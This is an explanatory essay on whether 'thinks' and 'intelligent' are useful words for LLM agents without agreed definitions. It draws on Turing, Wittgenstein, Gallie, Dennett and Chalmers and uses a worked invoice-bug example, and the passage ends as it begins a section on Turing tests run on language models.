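# Whether "thinking" and "intelligence" are useful words for LLM agents when nobody agrees on their definition

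## LLM agents and the question Turing put in place of "Can machines think?"

An LLM agent is a computer program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a large language model (LLM), acting on the text it returns, and feeding the results into the next call. People use agents to write software, search the web and help with research. Many of them say that agents think or are intelligent. Others disagree, and much of the disagreement is about the words, because researchers, companies and the public share no definition of "thinking" or "intelligence". In 1950, long before LLM agents existed, the British mathematician Alan Turing tried to avoid this dispute by replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a question about a game.

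### From a language model to an agent

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Engineers train it on an enormous body of text, by now almost the entire internet according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). At each position in that text, training adjusts the values to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. This lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the next token and the rest are the tokens before it. To produce text, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. After this initial training, developers usually train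 the model further on examples of instructions and good responses, and by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

A model on its own only turns text into more text. It keeps nothing from one call to the next unless someone puts it back into the input, and it can't open a file. A second piece of code, which engineers call the harness, makes it an agent. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. The harness builds the input (the prompt), reads the output, runs any tools the output calls for, and tracks the task's progress. It repeats this cycle of reasoning, acting and observing without a person steering each step.

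Suppose someone reports that invoices for customers in California sometimes show the wrong date. The harness assembles a prompt from the report, standing instructions and a list of available tools, including commands for searching the code, running the tests and editing a file. The model returns text that ends in a call to the search tool. The search happens only when the harness reads this call and runs it, adding the matching code to the prompt. Next, the model returns a request to run the tests. One test fails, and the harness adds the error message to the prompt. The model's next output contains a guess that the program converts the time of sale to London time before dropping the hour, which would move an evening sale in California to the following day. The output also contains an edit to one line of one file. The harness makes the edit and, at the model's next request, runs the tests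 again. They pass. The model returns a short summary with no tool call, so the harness stops.

The growing prompt serves as the agent's working memory. For longer jobs, the harness can also compress old material or save notes to a file and load them later.

The guess about London time is part of what researchers call a chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer or next action. Chain of thought first drew attention because it let models solve simple math word problems that take several steps. Each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use a partial result it has written down in later steps. Many products display this text as "thinking" or "reasoning", but the label doesn't establish that the text shows how the model reached its answer.

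In December 2026 the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The evaluation group METR rates tasks by how long they take people. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR reported steady exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can handle. For that update, it increased the number of test tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

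An engineer could tell the whole story of the invoice bug without the word "think", but she probably wouldn't. She might say that the agent thought the fault lay in the time zone, checked, and was right. A colleague might reply that the agent was only predicting text, even though the two of them could agree on every entry in the log.

### Why Turing would not define the words

Turing (1950) opens *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" and says that the discussion should begin by defining "machine" and "think". He doesn't define them, because he considers it "dangerous" to base the definitions on how the words are normally used. If common usage determined what "think" means, he argues, it would be hard to avoid concluding that a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll should settle both the meaning of the question and its answer, which he calls "absurd".

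Turing's argument confuses using a poll to find out what a word means with using one to find out whether the word applies to something. A survey of English speakers can show what most of them mean by "fish", but not whether whales have gills. Someone who takes the meaning of "think" from common use could accept a poll on what the word means and still insist on examining the machine to find out whether it thinks. The absurdity of deciding by poll whether machines can think therefore doesn't rule out common use as a guide to meaning, though Turing seems to want it to.

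Turing gives a better reason for not settling the question by poll later in the paper, where he answers people who say that a machine will never be kind, learn from experience, or do something really new. He writes that a man sees thousands of machines in his lifetime, finds them ugly and limited to narrow purposes, and concludes that all machines must be like that. A poll in 1950 would have collected conclusions of this sort, drawn from steam engines and adding machines, and revealed little about computers that did not exist yet.

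Turing did narrow down "machine". He wanted to allow every kind of engineering technique but exclude human beings "born in the usual manner". These aims conflict, because a biologist might one day rear a complete person from a single cell, which would be a feat of engineering, yet no one would call the result a thinking machine. He therefore admitted only digital computers. He also wanted to allow a machine that works although its builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, because they used a largely experimental method. LLMs, which van Duijn and colleagues describe as still largely a black box, fit that description well. With an agent, it is also unclear where the machine begins and ends, a difficulty Turing had no need to consider. In the invoice example, the model produced the idea about time zones and the harness handled the files, so "Does it think?" might be a question about the model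 or about the two together.

### The rules of the game

Instead of defining the terms, Turing replaced the question with one he considered closely related and "expressed in relatively unambiguous words". The new question is based on a party game he called the imitation game. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and must determine which is the woman. The interrogator may ask either of them anything. They reply in typewriting, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the interrogator cannot judge by their voices. A tries to cause a wrong identification, while B tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought B's best strategy was probably to tell the truth, although saying that she is the woman helps little because A can say the same.

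Turing then has a machine take the part of A and asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as when the game is between a man and a woman. He wrote that questions of this form replace "Can machines think?"

Copeland (2004), in his introduction to Turing's paper, points out that the game with a man and a woman provides the baseline for judging the machine. The machine does well if interrogators are wrong about it as often as they are wrong about a man pretending to be a woman. Some readers have concluded that the computer must also pass for a woman. Copeland thinks this unlikely, because Turing later in the same paper gives the part of B, originally the woman's, to a man, and elsewhere speaks of the machine pretending to be a man.

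Turing thought the game had the merit of drawing a "fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual capacities. He did not want to penalize a machine for failing to shine in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an airplane. The questions can test almost any intellectual ability, and his examples ask for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34957 and 70764, and a chess move. The imagined witness pauses for about half a minute before giving the sum as 105621, which is too low by 100. Turing doesn't remark on the error, but he says later that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

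Turing also considered the objection that a machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what a man does, and so fail the game. He called the objection very strong, and answered only that nobody need be troubled by it if some machine does play the game satisfactorily. As Copeland observes, passing the game is therefore at most sufficient for thinking, and failing it does not show that a machine cannot think. Turing claimed to offer a "criterion", and Copeland rejects the common reading that he gave an operational definition, which fixes the meaning of a word by a procedure for measuring it. Under such a definition, a machine that thought in its own way and failed the game would be a contradiction in terms, but Turing clearly believed that there could be one.

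This matters for agents because their strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's. The invoice agent makes its repair through tool calls and error messages that no one would mistake for a human conversation, but under Turing's argument that does not count against it.

### "Too meaningless to deserve discussion"

Turing put his own beliefs on record about a third of the way through the paper, in the form of two predictions. In about fifty years, he wrote, it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. In other words, the machine would get away with it at least three times in ten. (Some commentators have reported the figure the wrong way round, as a forecast that machines would fool people 70 percent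 of the time.)

Turing believed the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". But he predicted that by the end of the twentieth century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object.

Turing rejected a Gallup poll as a way to answer "Can machines think?", but a poll could check his forecast that people would change how they use the word "think". He never says that this change would show that machines think. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, interprets it as a cultural shift in how the public perceives machines. He thinks this is partly why Turing wanted ordinary people as interrogators, since experts might be too close to the subject to notice the shift.

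Critics have also found a contradiction here, because the longest section of the paper, "Contrary Views on the Main Question", discusses the supposedly meaningless question. Gonçalves answers that Turing never takes up the question directly, but sets out nine objections to machine intelligence and meets them through the imitation game. This is true of most of the replies, but Turing admits at the start of the section that he cannot altogether abandon the original form of the problem, because people will disagree about whether his substitute is appropriate. To judge whether the game is a good substitute for thinking, readers need some idea of what thinking is, and Turing evidently supposed that his readers had one, with or without a definition.

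In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, taken to the extreme, this means the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person. Instead of arguing the point forever, people keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks". An examiner asks questions to find out whether a student has understood a poem or merely memorized it, and Turing proposed to treat the machine the same way. The comparison shows that people apply the word "thinks" to each other without defining it or looking inside, but not that they should extend the convention to something built quite differently. People may trust the convention for each other because they are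 built alike.

### The BBC discussion of 1952

Turing returned to the subject in a BBC radio discussion with Jefferson, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the mathematician Max Newman. According to the King's College archive's record of the typescript, the BBC recorded it on 10 January 1952 and broadcast it on the Third Programme on 14 and 23 January. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Proudfoot cites a BBC estimate of roughly 100,000 listeners.

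Braithwaite, chairing *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), opened by saying that it all depends on what one includes in thinking. Jefferson didn't want to waste much time on a definition, but he eventually defined thinking as the sum total of what the brain of a man or animal does. That definition would exclude computers, since a computer is neither. Jefferson then asked Turing whether he had a mechanical definition. Turing said that if he had to give one, he could probably say only that thinking was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". He added, "I don't really see that we need to agree on a definition at all."

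Turing proposed to separate the properties of a brain that the speakers wanted to discuss from those they did not. His extreme example was that the brain has the consistency of cold porridge. Nobody wants to argue that a machine can't think because it is too hard to be a brain. He then described a changed version of his test. A jury, whose members should not be experts on machines, questions one hidden contestant at a time, sometimes a machine and sometimes a man, and the machine passes if it fools a considerable proportion of them. To avoid begging the question, he preferred to call machines that pass "Grade A" rather than call this a test of whether they think. He said that whether any machine could pass was not the same question as whether machines think, but was close enough for the purpose. He expected it to take at least 100 years for a machine to pass with no questions barred. That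 is much longer than his 1950 forecast, but the test was also harder, since the earlier one allowed only five minutes of questioning and let the interrogator be right most of the time.

The brain's resemblance to cold porridge was easy to dismiss as irrelevant to thinking, but the speakers disagreed about other properties. Jefferson wanted to include emotions, hunger, fatigue and the worry of making a living. Braithwaite thought that a machine might need something like appetites to learn from experience in general, but he did not count feeling as part of thinking. In his view, a machine had only to solve, or make a good attempt at solving, the intellectual problems its environment presented. Newman suggested that the doubtful cases begin with solving mathematical problems for which no method is known. He believed that if a machine could imitate a mathematician's "sudden pounce on an idea",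 everyone would agree that it had begun to think. AI systems now solve problems of that kind, but people still disagree about whether they think.

Turing told the others that if he described in more detail how a machine could reason by analogy, they would probably say that they saw how a machine could do all that, but wouldn't call it thinking. He explained that once people can follow cause and effect at work, they see only "unimaginative donkey-work", which makes it tempting to define thinking as the mental processes we don't understand. In a 1948 report, quoted by Gonçalves, he had similarly written that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Newman answered the same reaction by saying that someone who looked at the mosaics in the churches of Ravenna through binoculars might decide that they aren't pictures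 at all, only little colored stones with cement in between. The engineer's colleague, who says that the agent is only predicting text, is likewise right about the parts but may be looking too closely to see what they form.

Proudfoot reports that several listeners polled by the BBC complained that the speakers had avoided giving a definition. They had a point, because choosing a list of properties instead doesn't end the disagreement. Jefferson and Braithwaite wanted different lists, so part of the dispute became about which properties to include. But a list is easier to work with, because each property can be checked separately. One can check whether an error message changes what the invoice agent does next, whether the agent keeps anything after the job is finished, and whether it can repair a kind of fault that was missing from its training data.

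Turing's proposal leaves three questions open for LLM agents. The first is whether people can use a word usefully without agreeing on its definition, as those four did for three-quarters of an hour. The second is what the Turing test contributes now that language models can pass versions of it. Ball reports in *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?* that expert speakers at a Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper judged the test pretty meaningless, whereas Gonçalves defends it as a thought experiment that gave early warning of what computers would be able to do. The third is whether to leave minds out of it and ask what an agent's work is worth, which means asking whether it can fix the invoices and how much a programmer would have been paid to fix them.

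## How a word can be useful without an agreed definition

Most people could not define most of the words they use, and they rarely need to. "Weed" has no botanical definition, but when a gardener asks a helper to pull up the weeds, the helper understands which plants the gardener means and pulls up roughly the right ones. The word is also of some use for prediction, since weeds tend to spread fast, and it helps people decide what goes on the compost heap.

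"Thinks" can be useful in the same way when people talk about an LLM agent. When the engineer in the invoice example says that the agent thought the fault lay in the time zone, her colleague learns why it edited one line and not another. He can also predict that it will look at the code that handles dates. If their manager hears the remark and, because of it, lets the agent change the billing system unsupervised, the word may have been a poor basis for that decision, even if it was useful to the two engineers.

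### Family resemblance

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the best-known explanation of how people manage without definitions. *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* reprints the passage with a commentary by Shawver. Wittgenstein asks what all games have in common, and tells readers to look rather than assume there must be something. Many games have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it does not win or lose. Chess and tennis take different kinds of skill, and ring-a-ring-a-roses takes hardly any. Wittgenstein finds no feature that all games share, only overlapping similarities, which he calls "family resemblances" because they are like the build, eye color and gait that recur among members of a family. He also compares a concept to a thread, which is strong because many fibers overlap, even if no single fiber runs its whole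 length.

Shawver suggests trying the exercise on the word "thought". It can describe a chess player working through a combination step by step, or someone suddenly remembering where she left her keys, which involves no steps. A commuter lost in thought may have no goal, and a driver who thought the light was green just had a false belief. "Intelligent" has a similar range of uses, and can describe a quick learner, a tactful diplomat or a crow that bends a wire into a hook.

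The logician Gottlob Frege compared a concept to an area, and said that an area with vague boundaries isn't an area. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein answers that "Stand roughly there" is a good instruction even though the speaker draws no line on the ground. People measured distances in paces before anyone defined a pace as 75 centimeters, and the measure was usable even though it was inexact. Anyone who needs a boundary for a special purpose can draw one, but the word already worked for other purposes without it.

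Family resemblance explains how people learn "thinks" from examples and use it successfully. It helps much less in deciding whether an LLM agent thinks, because an agent resembles a thinking person in some ways and not in others, and the idea doesn't specify how much resemblance is enough. Wittgenstein knew that such cases could arise, and he imagines a chair that vanishes when someone goes to fetch it, comes back, then vanishes again. People have no rules for whether to call that a chair, and they haven't needed any to use the word.

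Wittgenstein considered whether a machine could think in the 1930s, in the notes known as the *Blue Book*. Livengood and Sytsma report in *Empirical Investigations* that he found the sentence "A machine thinks" somehow nonsensical, as if someone had asked whether the number 3 has a color. Many later speakers don't hear it that way. In a small online survey that predates LLM agents, Livengood and Sytsma asked separate groups of native English speakers whether a machine, a computer or a robot could think. The share answering yes was 26 percent of 65 people for a machine, 36 percent of 75 for a computer and 48 percent of 56 for a robot. Only the difference between "machine" and "robot" was statistically significant. Yet nearly everyone agreed that computers are machines, and everyone agreed that robots are. If changing the noun can change the answers that much, ordinary usage probably doesn't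 settle whether machines can think.

### Words that people use against each other

People care far more about whether a machine counts as intelligent than about whether solitaire counts as a game. For words whose application matters to people in this way, the British philosopher W. B. Gallie had a different explanation. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), he imagines a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no judges. One team relies on speed, another on direction, others on swerve or spin. All the supporters use "the champions" to mean the team that plays the game best, but each group applies it to its own team and tries to convert the rest. The teams all learned the game by imitating the same admired earlier players, but different features of those players' style impressed different teams. No general principle decides which team has done best, so the argument never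 ends, even though every side has real evidence to offer.

A concept is essentially contested, in Gallie's sense, if it meets five conditions:

- It credits someone or something with a valued achievement.
- The achievement is complex.
- People can reasonably rank its parts in different orders of importance.
- New circumstances can change what counts as achieving it, in ways nobody can predict.
- Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, and has some grasp of their criteria.

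Gallie admits that these conditions do not rule out simple confusion, where people argue because they use one word for two different things. He therefore adds two more conditions to justify continuing to use the word. All sides must accept the authority of a common model, which he calls the exemplar, and their competition must plausibly help to maintain or improve what the model achieved. His real examples are art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life.

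"Intelligent" fits most of this description well. It is a term of praise, and it covers speed, breadth, originality, judgment and learning from few examples, which people rank differently. What counts as intelligent also changes as machines improve. Playing good chess, for example, is less impressive in a machine than it once was. Human beings could serve as the exemplar. "Thinks" fits less well because it doesn't name an achievement, since someone who thinks badly is still thinking.

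*When I say … essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) finds the same pattern in medical education, where people argue about "competence" with evidence and passion but rarely agree. Bowker reads Gallie as saying that disagreement is a defining feature of essentially contested concepts, and that sharper definitions or better data will not remove it.

If "intelligent" is a word of this kind, its best defense is that arguing over it does some good. When people insist that real intelligence requires some further ability, for example, researchers can test for that ability. But Gallie calls his own defense "conditional in the extreme" and warns that such arguments can do more harm than good. Contested words also communicate badly. A stranger who hears someone call a team "the champions" learns which team the speaker supports but very little about how it bowls. Likewise, someone who hears that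 an agent "isn't really intelligent" may learn very little about the agent.

### Words for things whose nature is still unknown

Gallie contrasts contested concepts with rival scientific hypotheses, which researchers can decide between using accepted methods. Perhaps "thinks" belongs with scientific terms. In the 1970s the American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that some words pick out a kind of thing whose nature the speakers don't yet know. People in 1700 knew that water filled lakes and fell as rain, although no one had heard of hydrogen or oxygen. On this view, "water" meant whatever has the same underlying nature as the stuff in the lakes. Chemists later discovered what that nature is, rather than deciding it. Likewise, fool's gold was never gold, even when no one could tell the two apart.

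On this view, people point to clear samples of thinking, such as someone working out a sum, and use "thinks" for whatever process goes on there. Turing was pointing in this way when he said on the BBC that thinking was a sort of buzzing in his head. The lack of a definition is then not a problem, because a definition comes at the end of an inquiry. Koslicki and Massin observe that philosophers and scientists who debate a definition typically assume that they are asking about the thing itself, and not just about a word or a concept. Whether an agent thinks would be a question of fact, to be answered by studying brains and language models.

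However, the samples do not show which underlying nature matters. A person doing a sum is undergoing a biological process in nerve cells and also carrying out steps that could in principle run on other hardware. If "thinks" names the biological process, no LLM agent thinks, but if it names the steps, some agents may. A chemist can settle whether a liquid is water because everyone accepts composition as the test, but neuroscientists and computer scientists have no such agreement about thinking.

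A word may also cover things with different underlying natures. What people called jade, for example, turned out to be two different minerals. The philosopher David Chalmers expects this to be normal. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), he says that many different things deserve to be called "genes" because each explains a different part of what biologists want genes to explain. "Thinking" seems at least as likely as "gene" to refer to several different things.

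### Replacing the word

In 1950, the philosopher of science Rudolf Carnap proposed a procedure he called explication, in which a theorist replaces a vague everyday concept with a precise one for a particular purpose. The new concept should be exact, similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases, fruitful (meaning that many general laws can be stated with it) and, if possible, simple. An explication can be more or less satisfactory for its purpose, but not true or false.

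Carnap's example was "fish", which zoologists narrowed so that it no longer covers whales. Chalmers quotes the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, who insists that the whale is a fish while granting that, unlike other fish, it has lungs and warm blood. The narrator has his biology right but has no use for the narrower meaning, which is useful to a zoologist who wants to predict an animal's anatomy.

Turing's replacement of "Can machines think?" with the imitation game resembles an explication, although he replaced a question and did not claim to say what "think" means. He says that the new question is "closely related" to the old one. Livengood and Sytsma ask how closely related it needs to be, and how anyone could judge that without first clarifying what "machine" and "think" mean.

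Wittgenstein compares defining a vague concept to drawing a sharp picture to match a blurred one. If the blurred picture shows a fuzzy red rectangle, several sharp rectangles would match it about equally well, but a circle would not. If the colors merge with no outline, he writes, "Anything—and nothing—is right". He thought that people who look for definitions in ethics and aesthetics are in that hopeless position.

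"Intelligent" seems to have clear cases but no agreed boundary. Nearly everyone agrees that Newton was intelligent and that a brick is not, so any definition that gets those cases wrong can be rejected. But many definitions get every agreed case right and still classify LLM agents differently. This is why researchers could each propose a reasonable way to score intelligence without settling the argument.

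Keeping the old word for the new concept has a drawback, because listeners bring the old associations with them. Chalmers treats this as a matter of "the ethics of terminology", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. The label affects which questions people ask and which conclusions seem natural to them, though it might not matter to an ideally rational listener.

### Prediction and the intentional stance

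Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher, made the main argument that words like "thinks" and "believes" are useful because they help us predict behavior. He distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the state of its parts. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, as people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and goals, and predict that it will do what makes sense given them.

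van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, illustrate the intentional stance with a person running toward a bus stop. An observer who supposes that the runner wants to catch the bus can predict that she will wave to the driver, and needs no knowledge of her nerves and muscles. They argue that the same kind of talk often pays with LLMs. It lets users make a request briefly, explain an error ("the system confuses X for Y") and plan what to type next.

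The engineer, for example, says the invoice agent thinks the fault lies in the time zone, so she expects it to look for the line that converts the time of sale, change it and run the tests again. Her colleague is right that the agent is predicting text, but he can't use that to predict which text comes next unless he does the network's arithmetic, which takes billions of operations for every token. The design stance works better for the harness. Only someone who knows that the harness discards old material when the prompt grows too long would foresee that the agent will search the same file twice.

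Critics object that the intentional stance applies to far too many things. A thermostat behaves as if it believed the room was cold and wanted it warmer, but surely it has no beliefs. Dennett accepted that the stance applies to a thermostat and denied that this does any harm. Talk of beliefs adds nothing in that case, because anyone who knows how the switch works can already predict everything the device will do. It is useful for people because it allows predictions that nobody could make in practice by other means. Dennett saw only a difference of degree between the two cases. If engineers gave the thermostat more sensors, more ways to act and more varied things to respond to, there would be no single moment at which it began to have real beliefs.

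An LLM agent sits well above the thermostat on this scale, since knowing its design isn't enough to predict its repairs. People can measure how far above by writing down the predictions they make from the intentional stance and counting how often they are right. These predictions will probably be least accurate where an agent's mistakes are unlike a person's, because taking the stance means assuming that the agent will do the sensible thing.

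Van Dijk and colleagues go further and hold that asking about "real" understanding misses the point, because no one can observe mental states from outside, in people or in machines. That doesn't follow from the usefulness of the stance. Scientists regularly draw conclusions about things they can't observe directly, and a person who asks whether an agent really understands may want to know something other than what it will do next. Van Dijk and colleagues do allow that different communities need different things. Researchers who want to explain an LLM, and not just work with it, may have good reason to avoid the vocabulary of beliefs if it fits badly with what they know about brains.

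### Banning the word

The engineer and her colleague agree about every entry in the log but disagree about whether the agent thinks. Chalmers has a test for whether such a dispute is verbal, meaning that it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. He takes an example from the psychologist William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel keeps to the far side of the trunk, always facing him, and people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing from north of the squirrel to east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Distinguishing these two meanings settles the dispute.

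Chalmers's test for verbal disputes avoids definitions, because it is often hard to say what each side means by a word. He bars the word and asks the two sides to restate part of their dispute in a sentence they still disagree about. If they can, the dispute was at least partly about the facts, and otherwise it was probably verbal. For example, people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer will still disagree about whether he stabbed his ex-wife when "murderer" is barred. But if the dispute is over whether Pluto is a planet, they may have nothing left to disagree about once they can't use "planet".

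Suppose the two engineers agree to stop using "thinks", as well as synonyms like "reasons", "understands" and "figures out", which would restart the same argument. They may still disagree about several things.

| What they may still disagree about | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent will cope with a kind of bug that was missing from its training data | Planting new kinds of bug and counting the repairs |
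| Whether the text about London time had any effect on the edit | Deleting or changing that text and seeing whether the model makes the same edit |
| Whether the agent will use next week what it found out today | Looking at what the harness saves, then giving it a related job |
| Who answers for a wrong repair | A decision by the company or a court |
| Whether there is any experience while the agent runs | No method that both sides accept |

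Some items in such a list may not be part of the original dispute. Chalmers suggests asking, roughly, whether the parties would agree about the original sentence if they came to agree about the new one. Before running any experiment, the engineer can ask her colleague whether he will say the agent thinks if it repairs nine out of ten new kinds of bug. If he says no, the repairs may be well worth knowing about, but they aren't what the two of them are arguing over. Newman predicted on the BBC that everyone would agree a machine had begun to think once it could imitate a mathematician's sudden idea. His prediction was wrong because many people turned out to have been arguing about something else.

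For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers adds a device he calls the subscript gambit. For example, "thinks₁" could mean that a system produces intermediate steps that change what it does next, and "thinks₂" could mean that it does this and also has experiences. Both engineers might accept that the agent thinks₁ and admit they have no idea whether it thinks₂. If one of them still asks whether thinking is *really* thinks₁ or thinks₂, the only thing left to investigate is how people use the word, or how they ought to.

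The test is harder to apply to disagreements about experience. If the engineers also bar "experience", "feels" and "conscious", they may be unable to state their disagreement, and the simple version of the test would then count it as verbal. Chalmers makes an exception here. He argues that some concepts are so basic that a language has no simpler words for what is at issue. He calls disputes over them "bedrock" and treats "ought" and "conscious" as likely examples. Dennett disagreed about consciousness. He held that once people have settled what a system can discriminate, report and do, any further question about whether it is conscious is empty. *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism* partly supports Dennett. It concludes that one well-known dispute, between philosophers who say there are no conscious states and philosophers who say there are and that they are physical, is only about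 how to make an indeterminate term precise. So if the colleague means by "thinks" that the agent has experiences, barring the word leaves the engineers with a question that philosophers can't agree is a real one, though they can at least stop treating it as a disagreement about bugs.

A verbal dispute can still matter. Chalmers points out that the words of a law or a contract can decide what happens to people, and that a word like "torture" carries a judgment. If the colleague's real objection is that salespeople should not tell customers that the agent thinks, he is arguing about a word, but the answer may affect what customers do. It is also easy to call a dispute verbal too soon. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal takes on a heavy burden of proof, because philosophers usually choose their words with care.

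In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton examines an academic version of the engineers' quarrel, the debate over whether an LLM has said something when it outputs "The capital of France is Paris". Leighton finds that most participants agree about what LLMs do but disagree about what speaking requires. Some require a speaker to have certain intentions, while others require the right causal links to the world, or a function acquired by evolution. Each requirement is useful elsewhere, but making it a condition of speaking at all excludes LLMs by definition. Leighton proposes asking instead in what sense LLMs take part in language, and for which purposes.

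The proposal usefully distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. An LLM responds to norms, in that it adjusts and repairs what it has said when someone corrects it, but it does not own them, because it does not treat its claims as commitments for which others can hold it to account. Leighton assumes that LLMs have no beliefs or intentions. Dennett would not have assumed this, but the distinction doesn't depend on it. The distinction is also directly relevant to who is responsible when a repair is wrong.

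### Submarines and airplanes

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the best-known dismissal of the question of whether machines can think in *The threats to computing science*, an address in Austin, Texas, in November 1984. He complained that the founders of computing had left the field confused about its own subject. Turing, he said, had looked for criteria to settle the question, which Dijkstra called "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim".

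Barring the word "swim" shows what is right about Dijkstra's comparison. English speakers don't usually say that submarines swim, but two people who disagreed about it would still agree about the propeller, the ballast tanks, the speed and the depth. Without the word, they would have nothing left to argue about. Dijkstra himself was concerned with how to design programs without getting lost in their complexity, and deciding whether to call a program a thinker didn't help with that.

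The submarine comparison works because people know all the relevant facts about submarines. With the invoice agent, at least five questions remain open even if nobody uses the word "thinks", and some of them matter a good deal to whoever owns the billing system. Using the comparison to dismiss those questions treats a dispute that is partly about facts as if it were only about words.

Meyer, in *Yes, AI is intelligent. Prove me wrong* (2026), uses airplanes to argue for the opposite conclusion. Critics, he says, conclude that AI is not intelligent at all because it is not intelligent in the way people are. He argues that the same reasoning would prove that airplanes don't fly, since birds fly by flapping their wings and airplanes don't.

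This reply correctly answers that particular inference. A different mechanism doesn't disqualify a machine when the word names a result, and "fly" names a result, roughly moving through the air without falling. Other words name a process. Yeast makes alcohol by fermenting sugar, but a chemical plant can make the same alcohol from ethylene gas without fermenting anything. If "thinks" is like "fly", what an agent achieves can show that it thinks. If "thinks" is like "ferment", the achievement is only evidence about the process, and that evidence is weaker when there are more ways to reach the same result.

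People use "think" both for what someone produces and for what goes on inside them. They call a plan well thought out because the plan is good, but they also say "I was thinking about it all night" when they had nothing to show for it in the morning. *Can Machines Think?*, an early response to Turing, describes the resulting objection that a machine might duplicate a person's outward behavior but not the activities inside. The paper calls this in a sense "a puzzle of our own making", because people define machines as things without thought or feeling and then find it absurd that one might think. This is a fair point about the word "machine", but it doesn't settle what goes on inside any particular machine.

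Meyer's case is easier to make for "intelligent" than it would be for "thinks", because "intelligent" depends more on results. He argues that AI tools give every sign of intelligence, so those who deny it have the burden of proof. He says they should devise an experiment, with clear criteria, in which people succeed and the tools fail. He also says that individual mistakes don't disprove intelligence, since Newton stuck a needle in his eye and Voltaire mocked the idea that fossils were the remains of ancient animals.

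An experiment of the kind Meyer asks for could show that the tools lack a particular ability. It could show that they aren't intelligent only if both sides had already agreed that intelligence requires that ability, and they haven't. Without that agreement, his opponents can dismiss any success by the tools and he can dismiss any failure, so his hypothesis is harder to refute than he intends.

### When an undefined word fails

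An airplane lacks most of the abilities that go with flight in birds, such as perching, feeding itself and landing in a tree. The word "fly" still causes no trouble because everyone already knows which abilities are missing.

Wittgenstein uses the name "Moses" to explain how a word can depend on many features at once. Someone who uses the name may have in mind the man who led the Israelites out of Egypt, the child taken from the Nile, and so on, without having decided how much of this could prove false before he would give up the name. If one description turns out to be false, he relies on another. Wittgenstein thinks this makes the name no less useful, just as a table is no less useful for having four legs and so sometimes wobbling.

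"Thinks" also relies on features that usually occur together. A person who thinks through a hard bug can usually explain how she found it, fix easier bugs of the same kind, remember it next week, recognize when a problem is beyond her, and take responsibility if her fix fails. She also has experiences. Because these features nearly always occur together in people, speakers have never had to decide which ones the word requires, and a listener who learns of one can safely assume the others. An undefined word fails when a new case has only some of the features and the listener still assumes the rest.

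This may happen to the manager. "It thought the problem through" was true in the sense the engineer intended, and her colleague, who had read the log, understood it that way. The manager has only heard the sentence used about people, so he infers that the agent now knows the billing code, will remember the time-zone trap, and would have spoken up if it had been unsure. But the harness may have saved nothing, and nobody has checked whether the agent's confidence tracks its accuracy. The double meaning can mislead him even if nobody meant to exploit it. An agent's missing features also change, unlike an airplane's, because a new release may add a memory that the previous one lacked.

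Wittgenstein said people could use whatever words they liked, as long as the words didn't keep them from seeing the facts. The engineer can keep using the word with her colleague. But she would do better to tell the manager that the agent found the fault and tested the repair, that it will start from nothing next time, and that someone should check the other invoices before the agent works on the billing system again.

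## Turing tests run on language models

For decades no program did well at Turing's game. ELIZA, the early program that people mention most often, wasn't meant to play it. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA in the 1960s, and it works by matching patterns. If someone types "I am worried about my exam," it can find the words "I am," change "my" to "your" and return "How long have you been worried about your exam?" Its best-known script imitates a psychotherapist, who can reasonably answer almost any remark with a question. Some users reacted as if ELIZA understood them, a tendency researchers now call the ELIZA effect. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) recounts that people came to treat ELIZA as a candidate for the Turing test despite Weizenbaum's objections.

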